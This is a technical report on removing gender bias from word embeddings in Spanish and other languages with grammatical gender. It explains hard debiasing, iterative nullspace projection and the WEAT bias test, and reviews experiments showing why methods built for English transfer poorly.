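# Removing gender bias from word embeddings in Spanish and other languages with grammatical gender

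## Grammatical gender, word vectors and the English method of removing bias

The English phrase *the good nurse* has two Spanish translations, *la buena enfermera* for a woman and *el buen enfermero* for a man. The article, adjective and noun all change with the nurse's gender. Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2019) use this pair in *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender* to explain why methods for removing gender bias from English word embeddings cannot be applied directly to Spanish.

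Those methods work on word embeddings, or word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. A program computes each word's vector from the words that occur around it in a large body of text. In vectors from English news text, *nurse* is closer to *she* than to *he*. A nurse may be of either sex, so the difference reflects a stereotype in the text, and an engineer has good reason to remove it. The vector for the Spanish word *enfermera* is also closer to words for women, but it should be, because *enfermera* means a female nurse. Removing its female component would remove part of the word's meaning, but leaving every vector unchanged would keep the real stereotypes. For example, in a space that holds both Spanish and English vectors, Zhou and colleagues found that *abogado* (male lawyer) was closer to *lawyer* than *abogada* (female lawyer) was.

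Such differences can bias the results of programs that use word vectors. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, imagine a search engine that uses vectors to rank the web pages of doctoral students in computer science. If two pages differ only in the names John and Mary, the engine ranks John's page higher because the vectors place computing terms nearer to male names.

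Researchers have tried four remedies for languages with grammatical gender, all of which borrow tools or tests from the work on English. The first applies the English methods with small changes. The second removes only the bias and keeps grammatical gender, which requires distinguishing a semantic direction in the vector space from a grammatical one. The third removes both the bias and grammatical gender. The fourth rebalances the training text, for instance by counterfactual data augmentation, which adds copies of sentences with the gender of the people in them changed.

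### Grammatical gender and agreement

Grammatical gender is the class a language assigns to each noun. Spanish, French and Italian have two classes, masculine and feminine, and German adds a neuter. Articles, adjectives and some other words take forms that match the noun's gender, which is called agreement. In *Number of Genders*, the linguist Corbett defines gender by agreement, so a language has genders only if there is evidence for them outside the nouns.

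McCurdy and Serbetçi (2020), in *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings*, illustrate agreement with *el niño pequeño* (the small boy) and *la niña pequeña* (the small girl). The English words *the* and *small* don't change with gender. Linguists class English as a "natural gender" language because it marks male and female only on pronouns like *he* and *she* and in a fairly small set of nouns, such as *husband* and *wife*.

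Corbett, in *Systems of Gender Assignment*, found that 112 of 257 sampled languages have grammatical gender. In 53 of them, a noun's gender depends on its meaning alone, and in the other 59 it depends on both meaning and form. The Surrey Morphology Group's *Grammatical Features Inventory* also finds some semantic basis in every gender system. In Spanish, this basis is clear in nouns for people, which are generally masculine for men and feminine for women. For things, the ending is the better guide. Most nouns in *-o* are masculine and most in *-a* are feminine, though *la mano* (hand) and *el mapa* (map) are exceptions.

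The gender of a noun that names a thing has little to do with its meaning. The word for the sun is masculine in Spanish (*el sol*) and feminine in German (*die Sonne*), while the word for the moon is feminine in Spanish (*la luna*) and masculine in German (*der Mond*). Russian nouns with similar meanings can also differ in gender, as with *stul* (chair, masculine), *taburetka* (stool, feminine) and *kreslo* (armchair, neuter). Yet Corbett reports that rules predict the gender of at least 85 per cent of nouns in every language that linguists have studied carefully. For things, these rules mostly depend on the word's form, so a noun's gender is no evidence that speakers think of the thing as male or female.

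Many nouns for people are two-form nouns, with a masculine and a feminine form, such as *enfermero* and *enfermera* (nurse) or *doctor* and *doctora* in Spanish, and *Student* and *Studentin* in German. The grammatical gender of these nouns normally matches the sex of the person. But the Spanish masculine is also the default, so *los enfermeros* can be a group of nurses that includes women. Other nouns for people have only one form. The Spanish *estudiante* (student) and *testigo* (witness) stay the same for both sexes and only the article changes, while the French *médecin* (doctor) has only a masculine form. Zhou and colleagues leave nouns like *médecin* out of their analysis for simplicity.

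Grammatical gender therefore needs separating from semantic gender, the part of a word's meaning or associations that concerns being male or female. *Measuring Gender Bias in Word Embeddings of Gendered Languages* (Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan, 2022) divides semantic gender into matters of fact, such as a rooster being male, and social gender bias, such as the stereotyped association of doctors with men and nurses with women. Grammar and stereotype can conflict, as in the paper's example *fuerza* (strength), a feminine noun for a stereotypically masculine trait.

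### Word vectors, cosine similarity and projection

Word vectors rest on the distributional hypothesis, that words found in similar surroundings tend to have similar meanings. A program records which words occur within a few places of each other in a very large body of text. It then adjusts a list of numbers for each word, its vector, until words with similar neighbours have similar lists. Around 300 numbers per word are enough to capture most of what matters. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) examined GloVe vectors that came from a web crawl of 840 billion words and covered 2.2 million distinct ones. Word2vec and fastText are other widely used programs of this kind. All of them produce static embeddings, in which each word has a single vector for all its senses. Later language models such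 as BERT compute contextual embeddings, in which a word gets a new vector in each sentence.

This procedure does not separate meaning from grammar. As Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan explain, *luna* occurs with the article *la* and other words that agree with it. The same is true of *casa* (house), *madre* and *mujer* (woman). *Sol* and *libro* (book) occur with *el* and masculine adjectives, as do *padre* and *hombre* (man). A feminine noun for a thing can therefore end up closer to the words for women even if nobody has associated the thing with women. This does not happen in English, because *the* is used with every noun.

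The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of the corresponding entries of u and v, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If every vector has length 1, cosine similarity is u · v.

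Differences between word vectors also carry information. In good English vectors, *man* minus *woman* is close to *king* minus *queen*, and other pairs of male and female words differ in roughly the same way. This shared difference can be treated as a gender direction g. If g has length 1, the projection of a word vector w onto it is the number w · g, which measures how far w lies towards the male or female end.

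Bolukbasi and colleagues projected the word2vec vectors for occupations, trained on Google News, onto the line from *he* to *she*. *Homemaker*, *nurse* and *receptionist* were at the female extreme, and *maestro*, *skipper* and *protege* were at the male extreme. The positions agreed moderately well with American crowd workers' judgements of gender stereotypes, with a rank correlation of 0.51.

### Hard debiasing

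In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues used this geometry to derive a three-step method now known as hard debiasing. This report includes it as the origin of the later methods, not as current practice.

1. Find the gender direction. The 2016 team took ten pairs of words, among them *she* and *he*, *daughter* and *son*, *Mary* and *John*. One pair would be too noisy, since *man* is also an exclamation and a verb. For each pair they subtracted the midpoint from both vectors, then ran principal component analysis, which finds the line along which a set of vectors varies most. A single component accounted for most of the variation among the ten differences. That component, scaled to length 1, is g.

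2. Neutralise. For every word that ought to have no gender, subtract its component along g:

   w' = w − (w · g) g

   Then rescale w' to length 1. The new vector has a projection of exactly zero.

3. Equalise. Take pairs that should differ in gender and in nothing else, such as *grandmother* and *grandfather*. Let μ be the average of the two vectors and ν that average without its gender component, ν = μ − (μ · g) g. Replace the two words by

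   ν + √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g  and  ν − √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g

   They now share everything except gender, and lie equally far out on opposite sides.

A made-up example in two dimensions shows why the equalising step is needed. The first number is gender, with female positive, and the second is everything else. *Babysit* starts at (0.6, 0.8). Neutralising changes it to (0, 0.8), and rescaling gives (0, 1). *Grandmother* is (0.28, 0.96) and *grandfather* is (−0.6, 0.8). *Babysit* now has no gender component, but its cosine similarity is 0.96 to *grandmother* and only 0.80 to *grandfather*, because their second numbers differ. Equalising moves them to about (0.47, 0.88) and (−0.47, 0.88), so *babysit* has a similarity of 0.88 to each. Bolukbasi and colleagues prove that, in general, any neutralised word is equally close to both members of any equalised pair after the two steps.

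Equalising can remove useful distinctions. English speakers *grandfather* a regulation but never *grandmother* one, and a program that predicts text would lose that distinction. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore offer a softer version, which balances removing gender against preserving the original similarities. It removed less of the stereotyping in their tests.

The method has to identify which words to neutralise, and it assumes that a word is either gendered by definition, like *brother* or *businesswoman*, or should carry no gender. In English, it is practical to list the gendered words and treat the rest as neutral. Bolukbasi and colleagues searched the definitions in WordNet, a lexical database, for words such as *female*, *son* and *wife*, and filtered the results by hand. This gave them 218 gendered words in a working vocabulary of 26,377, or less than 1 per cent. They then used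 a linear classifier to extend the list to 6,449 of the full 3 million words. They concede that the choice is partly subjective, since *nursing* is neutral when it means the profession but not when it means feeding a baby. But few cases are disputed, and a short list of exceptions is a sensible design for a language that rarely marks gender. The method has no category for a word like the Spanish *luna* ("moon"), which is grammatically feminine but refers to something without a sex.

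The method worked largely as intended on English. Bolukbasi and colleagues automatically generated 150 analogies to *she* and *he* and asked ten crowd workers whether each one reflected a stereotype. At least half the workers saw a stereotype in 19 per cent of the analogies before debiasing and in 6 per cent after. For "he is to doctor as she is to", the original vectors gave *nurse* and the corrected ones gave *physician*. The researchers end by suggesting languages with grammatical gender as an interesting direction for further work, since most nouns in those languages carry a gender marker.

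### Iterative nullspace projection

Hard debiasing removes one direction, and gender turned out to occupy many. In 2019 Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed that words with the same original bias still cluster together after the operation, so that a classifier can recover the bias from the vectors that remain. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced in response, does not ask anyone to choose the directions. It finds them by training classifiers, in a loop:

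1. Label a set of word vectors with the attribute to remove, for example "male-biased" and "female-biased".
2. Train a linear classifier to predict the label. With two classes, such a classifier amounts to a single direction c, plus a threshold that separates one class from the other.
3. Project every vector x on the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors that have no component along c. If c has length 1, this is x' = x − (x · c) c.
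4. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors and project again.
5. Stop when no linear classifier does better than always guessing the commonest label, or after a fixed number of rounds. Combine all the projections into one matrix P, which then applies to any vector.

The formula in the third step is the 2016 neutralising formula with a learned direction in place of g. Each new direction is orthogonal to all the earlier ones, and with two classes each round removes at most one dimension. Of all the ways to remove the information a given classifier uses, orthogonal projection changes the distances between vectors least.

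Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe vectors for the 150,000 most common English words. They labelled the 7,500 words furthest towards *he* as male-biased, the 7,500 furthest towards *she* as female-biased and 7,500 near the middle as neutral, so the labels still depended on the old gender direction. Before the procedure, a linear classifier distinguished male-biased from female-biased words with 100 per cent accuracy. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3 per cent, about the level of chance. Removing ten learned directions reduced accuracy to 54.4 per cent, compared with 80.7 per cent after removing ten directions taken from hand-picked pairs like *she* and *he*.

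The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. A small neural network still recovered a word's bias from the projected vectors 85 per cent of the time. Professions also still tended to sit near words with a similar gender bias. Ravfogel and colleagues counted how many of each profession's hundred nearest neighbours had originally leaned male or female, and correlated that count with the profession's own original lean. The correlation fell only from 0.852 to 0.734 after projection. The researchers also point out that the outcome depends on the labelled examples and on how well those represent the words the user cares about.

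Two follow-ups address the damage that repeated projection does. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one well-chosen projection hides gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and preserves more of each word's neighbours. INLP did better, however, on the association test described below. *Shielded Representations* (2023) notes that each round shortens the vectors, so enough rounds would reduce them to zero, and proposes a non-linear variant that avoids this.

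INLP removes whatever the labels mark. In a language like Spanish, it can therefore remove a stereotype or, if it is given inanimate nouns labelled masculine and feminine, grammatical gender. It has no built-in list of words to leave unchanged, so a user who wants *madre* to stay female has to exclude it from the projection.

### The Word Embedding Association Test and the tests of quality

The standard measure of bias in word vectors is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan-Islam and colleagues adapted from the Implicit Association Test in psychology. In the original test, people sort words as fast as they can, and they are faster when the pairing feels natural to them. WEAT uses cosine similarity instead of reaction time.

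The test needs four lists. X and Y are equally long sets of target words, for example men's names and women's names. A and B are sets of attribute words, for example career words (*salary*, *office*) and family words (*home*, *wedding*). The association of one word w is its average similarity to A minus its average similarity to B:

s(w, A, B) = mean cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean cos(w, b) over all b in B

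If *John* has an average similarity of 0.30 to the career words and 0.20 to the family words, its score is 0.10. The test statistic adds up the scores of the X words and subtracts those of the Y words:

s(X, Y, A, B) = Σ s(x, A, B) − Σ s(y, A, B)

Researchers usually report the effect size, which puts the difference on a common scale:

d = [mean s(x, A, B) − mean s(y, A, B)] / standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over all w in X and Y together

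The largest possible value of d is 2. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. With the lists in this order, a positive d indicates the stereotyped association of men with career and women with family, and a negative d indicates the reverse.

A permutation test pools the X and Y words and splits the pool into two equal halves in every possible way. The p-value is the share of splits that give a larger statistic than the original X and Y sets. With eight names in each set, there are 12,870 splits. *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024), which applies WEAT to European languages, explains that the test is needed because a large effect size on its own may be an accident of how the vectors lie in the space.

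Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found d = 1.81 (p < 0.001) for names against career and family words. The psychological test on the same words, with 38,797 people, had given d = 0.72. The larger number does not mean that the vectors are more biased than the people, because WEAT treats words as its "subjects" and divides by the spread between words. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan published the final version of the work as *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*.

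WEAT scores are not fully reliable, even in English. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof by Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues that the test systematically overestimates bias, and Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan use at least eight words in every list to limit the problem. Vectors with a good score can also still contain other kinds of bias. After applying INLP, Ravfogel and colleagues found no significant association in any of three gender tests (p = 0.855, 0.302 and 0.761), but their neural network could still identify a word's bias from the same vectors.

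Any correction also has to leave the vectors fit for use, and three tests of quality recur.

- Word similarity: people rate how alike pairs of words are, and the test correlates their ratings with the cosine similarities. Hard debiasing hardly moved the scores on two such sets (62.3 to 62.4 and 54.5 to 54.1). INLP raised the correlation on SimLex-999, a widely used set, from 0.373 to 0.489, an improvement that *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* reproduced and left as an open question.
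- Analogy: the test counts how often vector arithmetic completes puzzles such as "man is to king as woman is to" correctly. Hard debiasing left this score at 57.0.
- Word translation: after an alignment of two languages in one space, the test checks whether the nearest English vector to a Spanish word is its translation. For *enfermera* and for *enfermero* the right answer is the same word, *nurse*.

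## What goes wrong when the English method is applied to Spanish

Hard debiasing needs three lists: pairs of words that define the gender direction, gendered words that the program should leave alone, and pairs to equalise. In English, a few hundred words are enough. Translating these lists and running the same program is the simplest way to debias Spanish vectors, but the translated lists do not work in Spanish as they do in English. The projection step also removes less than its formula suggests, in any language.

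The English method can fail in two ways when applied to Spanish, and discussions of the subject often conflate them. It can damage the vectors by removing information they should keep, such as the difference between *enfermero* and *enfermera*. It can also be ineffective, leaving in place something it should have removed, whether a stereotype or grammatical gender. Both can happen to the same vectors, but finding one does not show that the other is present.

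### The gender direction also contains grammatical gender

In English, *daughter* and *son* occur with the same articles and adjectives, so the difference between their vectors mostly reflects sex and whatever the text associates with it. *Hija* and *hijo* differ in that way too. But *hija* also occurs with *la*, *una* and *pequeña*, and *hijo* with *el*, *un* and *pequeño*. The difference therefore has an extra part:

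hijo − hija = s + a + noise

In each pair's difference vector, s comes from semantic gender, a comes from grammatical agreement, and the noise is specific to that pair. Principal component analysis over ten pairs reduces the noise but not a, which is present in all ten. Adding more pairs does not help, because Spanish words that differ in semantic gender nearly always differ in agreement too.

Zhou and colleagues found that in Spanish, the direction computed from such pairs has a cosine of 0.389 with a direction that separates masculine from feminine nouns. That overlap is moderate, but overlap of this kind is enough to make nouns for things look biased. *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?* (Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg, 2019) projected Italian nouns onto the line from *lei* (she) to *lui* (he). *Secolo* (century, masculine) scored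 0.073 and *zuppa* (soup, feminine) scored −0.079. On the English line from *she* to *he*, *manager* scores 0.06 and *nurse* −0.10, so *secolo* rates as more male than *manager*. McCurdy and Serbetçi likewise found that associations due to grammatical gender outweigh stereotyped ones. English methods cannot separate the two because they treat every gender signal as unwanted bias, as Xiao and Li (2026) note in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, which restates the problem for newer models.

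Subtracting a direction that mixes meaning and grammar can even create a gender association that was not there before. Suppose that semantic and grammatical gender had one axis each, with male and masculine positive. *Luna* (moon) is grammatically feminine and has no semantic gender, so we give it the invented position (0, −0.4). A gender direction with the overlap that Zhou and colleagues measured would be about (0.92, 0.39). The projection of *luna* onto it is −0.156, and subtracting that component moves the word to (0.14, −0.34). Its projection is now zero, but it keeps 85 per cent of its grammatical gender and now leans male in meaning. Real vectors have hundreds of dimensions and nobody has reported this effect for *luna*, but the arithmetic shows why a projection of zero does not make a Spanish word neutral.

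### The "neutral" list now holds words that need their gender

Bolukbasi's team listed the gendered words of English and treated all other words as neutral. Applying a translated list to Spanish would treat *el* and *la*, *bueno* and *buena*, and every noun for a thing as neutral, along with any noun with masculine and feminine forms that the list leaves out. A translated list will leave out most of these two-form nouns. For example, *nurse* is not on the English list because its definition does not mention sex, so a translator has no reason to add *enfermera*.

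An invented example in two dimensions shows what happens next. Let the first number be gender, with male positive, and the second everything else. *Enfermero* is (0.3, 0.9) and *enfermera* is (−0.4, 0.9). Their cosine similarity is

(0.3 × −0.4 + 0.9 × 0.9) / (0.949 × 0.985) = 0.74

so the two words are close but distinct. Neutralising sets the first number to zero and leaves (0, 0.9) for both. Their similarity is now 1. A program that has to choose between *la* and *el*, or between *buena* and *buen*, can no longer tell from the noun's vector which form agrees with it. In English the same operation on *nurse* costs nothing, because no other word in the sentence depends on the nurse's sex except a pronoun, and the noun does not determine the pronoun.

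In the example, *enfermera* lay further from zero than *enfermero*, and exempting the two words would preserve that imbalance. The equalising step removes it by moving the pair to (0.44, 0.9) and (−0.44, 0.9), which are symmetrical and still distinct. So the 2016 method already contains an operation that suits two-form nouns, provided that someone supplies every such pair. The list usually supplied is short, consisting of family words and the like, and the method neutralises all other words by default.

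The example also overstates the loss, because real vectors have around 300 numbers and traces of gender run through many of them. After a program removes one direction, *enfermero* and *enfermera* still differ along others, so the damage is partial. But the same traces make the method ineffective, because when more gender survives outside the chosen direction, the projection removes less bias as well as less grammar.

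### Word lists that do not survive translation

Some of the English word pairs have no useful Spanish translation. The ten pairs used to compute the gender direction include *her* and *his*, but Spanish uses *su* for both, so the difference between the two vectors is zero. *Herself* and *himself* become two-word phrases, which most sets of vectors don't include. *Gal* and *guy* can be translated as *chica* and *chico*, but so can *girl* and *boy*, so one pair may duplicate the other. The direction already mixes grammatical gender with the gender of people, and having perhaps seven usable pairs instead of ten also makes it noisier.

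Nouns for people cause more trouble. *Nurse* has two Spanish translations, the feminine *enfermera* and the masculine *enfermero*, so whoever translates a word list must choose between them or include both. Using only *enfermera* builds the stereotype into the list, while using only *enfermero*, the default form, adds masculine gender. Using both puts two words of opposite gender where the English method uses one neutral word.

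Nouns with a single form, like *estudiante* and *testigo*, can be neutralised without destroying a feminine form, because each has one vector that mixes its uses for men and for women, as an English noun does. But such a noun has no partner, so a method that balances pairs has to skip it. The French *médecin* is harder to handle. Its articles and adjectives are masculine even when the doctor is a woman, so its position on a gender direction reflects both grammar and stereotype. Zhou and colleagues worked with 58 Spanish occupations but only 23 French ones, because some French occupations have no separate masculine and feminine forms.

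Some feminine forms have a second meaning. *La música* can be a female musician but is usually music, and *la física* can be a female physicist but is usually physics. A static embedding has one vector for both senses, and the more common sense dominates it. The difference between *músico* and *música* therefore mostly separates musicians from music. Equalising such a pair does more harm than leaving it alone, because it gives both words the average of their non-gender components and so moves *músico* halfway towards music.

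The feminine form of a profession can also be the name of a subject, and this affected a list of analogies for female professions in *Is there Gender bias and stereotype in Portuguese Word Embeddings?* (Santana, Woloszyn and Wives, 2018). For *escritora* (female writer), the Portuguese vectors gave *poetisa* (female poet). For *matemática*, which means both "female mathematician" and "mathematics", they gave *astronomia* (astronomy), another subject.

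Literal translation also makes the word lists used to test for bias less reliable. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) revised the Spanish lists for the Word Embedding Association Test because the earlier ones followed the English too closely. Those lists kept names like *Amy*, which are uncommon among Spanish speakers and suggest the upper class, and translated *firearms* as *arma de fuego*, a correct phrase that people seldom use for a weapon. The nouns for science (*ciencia*, *geometría*) and art (*escultura*, *novela*) were also nearly all feminine, which can make the test's score misleading.

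If the word lists are wrong, the program misses some stereotyped words, which keep their bias, and wrongly neutralises or equalises other words, which lose part of their meaning.

### What remains when the projection is zero

Better word lists would not be enough, because zeroing the projection onto the gender direction leaves most of the vector unchanged. Gonen and colleagues came closest to testing the method on a gendered language under favourable conditions, but they were trying to remove the grammatical gender of inanimate nouns, not stereotypes.

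Grammatical agreement makes the vectors of same-gender nouns more similar. In Italian, most of the ten nearest neighbours of *gita* (trip, feminine) are feminine, and *viaggio* (journey, masculine) is not among the ten, although *journey* is among the ten nearest to *trip* in English. Gonen and colleagues compared 529 pairs of inanimate nouns from the Italian and English versions of SimLex-999. Italian pairs that shared a gender had an average cosine similarity of 0.442, and pairs of different gender averaged 0.385, a gap of 0.057. The English translations of the same two groups averaged 0.424 and 0.415, a gap of 0.009. Since the translations have nearly the same meanings, most of the Italian gap must come from gender.

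The researchers then ran hard debiasing on the Italian vectors. They used the word pairs from 2016 to define the gender direction and neutralised only the nouns from SimLex-999. This avoided the problem with the neutral list, because none of those nouns refers to a person. Every noun's projection onto the gender direction became zero, but the average similarities hardly changed. They were now 0.439 for nouns of the same gender and 0.390 for nouns of different gender, which left a gap of 0.049. Five-sixths of the gap's excess over the English gap remained.

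A little algebra explains why. For two word vectors u and v of length 1, and a gender direction g,

u · v = (u · g)(v · g) + the similarity from all other directions

Neutralising two words deletes the first term, the product of their gender projections, and leaves the rest unchanged apart from a small rescaling. If the projections are 0.1 and −0.1, slightly further from zero than those of *secolo* and *zuppa*, that term is −0.01. Deleting it raises the words' similarity by 0.01, but their differences in other dimensions remain. The effect is also small in English. Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average absolute projection of 0.08 for 327 occupations, so neutralising two typical occupations changes their similarity by less than 0.01.

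The Italian experiment therefore shows that the method was ineffective at removing grammatical gender. Such small changes suggest that it did these nouns little harm. The experiment does not show whether Italian stereotypes survive. Gonen and colleagues concluded that gender has to be removed from the surrounding words before training, and they went on to develop a method that does this.

The evidence on stereotypes comes from English embeddings. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested Bolukbasi's hard-debiased vectors. Excluding words on the gendered lists, they selected the 500 words that had originally leaned furthest towards *he* and the 500 that had leaned furthest towards *she*. A clustering program, given no gender labels, divided the thousand words into two groups. The groups matched the original lean of 99.9 per cent of the words before debiasing and still matched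 92.5 per cent afterwards. In a second test, a non-linear classifier trained on 1,000 biased words predicted the original lean of 4,000 others. Debiasing reduced its accuracy only from 98.25 to 88.88 per cent.

The debiased *nurse* is no closer to *she* than to *he*, but it is still close to *receptionist*, *caregiver* and *teacher*, which also leaned towards *she* before debiasing. The neighbour count for professions that Ravfogel and colleagues used on INLP comes from Gonen and Goldberg's paper. There, its correlation with a profession's original bias was 0.747 before hard debiasing and 0.606 after. Gonen and Goldberg argue that this closeness between stereotyped words is the more dangerous form of bias in practice. A program that sorts job applications can learn to prefer one group of stereotyped words to another without ever comparing a word with *he* or *she*.

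Some of the clustering reflects the words' meanings rather than bias. The words furthest towards the female end included *mums*, *bra* and *breastfeeding*, which are related in meaning but were missing from the lists of gendered words. The result for professions does not have this weakness, and it supports the same conclusion.

Bolukbasi and colleagues had noticed this problem and called it indirect bias. In their original vectors, *receptionist* was much closer to *softball* than to *football*, and they attributed 67 per cent of the similarity between *receptionist* and *softball* to the gender direction. After hard debiasing, *receptionist* ranked lower among the words closer to *softball* than to *football*, and *infielder* and *major leaguer* ranked higher. The method can work here because *receptionist* and *softball* have little else in common, so the small gender term makes up much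 of their similarity. It has far less effect on the similarity between *nurse* and *receptionist*, which share many contexts. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues chose other methods for their experiments for this reason. They expected projection to improve a vector's test score without changing the behaviour of a program that uses the vector.

The clustering test can't be interpreted the same way in Spanish as in English because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, agreement would separate masculine and feminine words into clusters even without stereotypes. The claim that hard debiasing leaves Spanish stereotypes in place is therefore an inference from English results and the algebra, though a strong one. A result from Swedish fits this inference. Swedish nouns are common or neuter rather than masculine or feminine, so grammar interferes much less with a direction from *he* to *she*. Even so, according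 to *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias*, Magnus Sahlgren and Fredrik Olsson found in 2019 that hard debiasing of Swedish vectors did not have the desired effect on the tasks they tested.

### How much damage researchers have measured

The common claim that English debiasing destroys grammatical information rests mostly on reasoning like the *enfermero* example rather than on direct measurements. In a standard reference for the problem, Zhou and colleagues ran hard debiasing on English vectors and then aligned the Spanish vectors to the result, which is different from debiasing the Spanish vectors themselves. The effect on translation was small and mixed. The share of English words whose nearest Spanish neighbour was a correct translation fell from 79.2 to 76.5 per cent, while the share in the opposite direction rose from 79.2 to 80.1 per cent.

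Santana and colleagues ran the simplest direct test, in Portuguese. They took the masculine form of a profession, subtracted *ele* (he), added *ela* (she), and checked whether the nearest word was the feminine form. It was in 18.18 per cent of cases before hard debiasing and in 3.03 per cent after it. This drop is what we would expect from the *enfermero* example. If both forms have lost their gender component, adding *ela* moves the sum away from the feminine form instead of towards it. But the experiment was small, and the researchers call it work in progress. They describe a list of fifty professions, yet the percentages fit six correct answers out of 33 before debiasing and one after. The vectors were also poor at the task even before debiasing.

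Shin, Song and colleagues (2020) ran the one larger test in Spanish, in *Neutralizing Gender Bias in Word Embeddings with Latent Disentanglement and Counterfactual Generation*. They used SemBias, a set of 440 English questions, which they translated and corrected by hand. Each question has four pairs of words. One pair differs in gender by definition, such as *gentleman* and *lady*, one reflects a stereotype, such as *doctor* and *nurse*, and the other two have nothing to do with gender. The program picks the pair whose vector difference best matches that between *he* and *she*, which should be the definitional pair if the vectors are good. For the Spanish version of hard debiasing, Shin and colleagues translated the English gender pairs and dropped any words that had no vector.

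Hard debiasing cut the share of correct Spanish answers from 70.98 to 41.76 per cent. The share of stereotyped answers, which should have fallen, rose from 17.38 to 27.55 per cent. On a subset of questions whose gendered words the debiasing programs had not used, correct answers fell from 84.61 to 21.12 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from choosing at random among the four pairs. The translated list of exceptions probably did not cover these words, so the program neutralised them, leaving no difference between them along the gender direction.

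Results from other languages complicate the obvious explanation, grammatical gender. *On the Generalization of Projection-Based Gender Debiasing in Word Embedding* (Fersini, Candelieri and Pastore, 2023) reports the same kind of test on three sets of English vectors, and hard debiasing lowered the score on all of them.

| Vectors | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
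| Spanish, fastText | 71.0 | 41.8 | Shin and colleagues |
| Korean, fastText | 80.4 | 41.4 | Shin and colleagues |
| English, GloVe | 80.2 | 88.0 | Shin and colleagues |
| English, GloVe | 83.5 | 80.9 | Fersini and colleagues |
| English, word2vec | 82.6 | 79.5 | Fersini and colleagues |
| English, fastText | 91.1 | 82.0 | Fersini and colleagues |

The Spanish loss of 29 points is far greater than any English one, but Korean, which has no grammatical gender, lost 39. Both experiments used translated word lists, which may account for much of the damage. On the subset of unused words, however, the Korean score rose from 76.26 to 89.23 per cent while the Spanish score fell sharply, as one would expect if grammar were to blame. The two results do not settle how much of the Spanish loss is due to grammatical agreement and how much to the word lists.

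The test also changes in translation. In English, *doctor* and *nurse* differ in gender only by stereotype, but if the Spanish version pairs *doctor* with *enfermera*, the words also differ by definition. Some of the "stereotyped" Spanish answers may therefore be defensible. The damage is specific to the method, since four other debiasing methods from research on English left the Spanish score between 69.6 and 75.2 per cent, close to where it started.

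None of these experiments measured gender agreement, for example by counting how often a program that uses the debiased vectors writes *el* where it should write *la*. Santana and colleagues tested whether the vectors could be used to get from a masculine form to a feminine one, and Shin and colleagues tested whether a gendered pair could still be distinguished from other pairs.

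## The view that English methods can be transferred

Hard debiasing with translated word lists lowered the Spanish vectors' SemBias score by 29 points. That result is evidence against only one method and one way of adapting it to Spanish, and there are better arguments for borrowing from English.

One argument for transferring English methods is that most languages have no alternative. A correction that respects grammar needs the gender of every noun and a list of nouns with both masculine and feminine forms, and few languages have the necessary software or curated lists. Researchers can't copy noun genders from one language to another, because they often differ. Labelled examples are scarce too, and in *Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure*, Shao, Ziser and colleagues (2025) say this is why most fairness studies use only English data. On this view, a transferred method is worth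 using in a language without its own tools if it does more good than harm.

Speakers of different languages also share many stereotypes. In *Gender Bias in Multilingual Embeddings and Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Zhao, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020) found gender bias in the occupational nouns of all four languages they examined (English, Spanish, German and French). An English list of stereotyped occupations is therefore a reasonable first draft of a Spanish one, even if it misses stereotypes specific to Spanish speakers.

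The most interesting argument is that a gender direction computed from English word pairs, unlike one computed from Spanish pairs, contains almost no grammatical agreement. If a model represents both languages in one space, and semantic gender has the same direction in each, then removing the English direction from the Spanish vectors would remove the stereotype and leave agreement intact, without a Spanish word list. Whether real models represent gender this way has to be tested.

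### Translated word lists

Besides hard debiasing, Shin and colleagues tried four other English methods with translated lists. One subtracts a gender direction based on common first names. Another uses a conceptor, a matrix that dampens gender-related directions instead of deleting them. The other two use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a vector and rebuilds it. One of them adds training terms that preserve the gender of words like *madre*.

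Shin and colleagues also designed a method of their own, which works in four steps:

1. An encoder turns each word vector into 300 new numbers, 295 for meaning and five for gender. Training on pairs such as *son* and *daughter* pushes the 295 numbers of the two words towards equality, while a classifier learns to tell male from female words by the other five.
2. A second network tries to predict the five gender numbers from the 295. Training adjusts the encoder until this prediction fails.
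3. For each word on the neutral list, a third network produces gender numbers with the opposite lean. If the classifier gives the original a score of 0.8, where 1 is male, the counterfactual version should score 0.2.
4. A decoder turns both versions back into word vectors, and their midpoint replaces the original.

Two variants constrain the shift between the original and the counterfactual. In the linear variant, the shift has to follow the average difference between male and female words, while in the kernel variant it can follow a curved path.

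| Method, on Spanish fastText vectors | Correct (%) | Stereotyped (%) | Unrelated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 17.4 | 11.6 |
| Subtraction, direction from names | 75.2 | 13.0 | 11.7 |
| Conceptor | 69.6 | 18.3 | 12.1 |
| Autoencoder | 73.2 | 15.6 | 11.3 |
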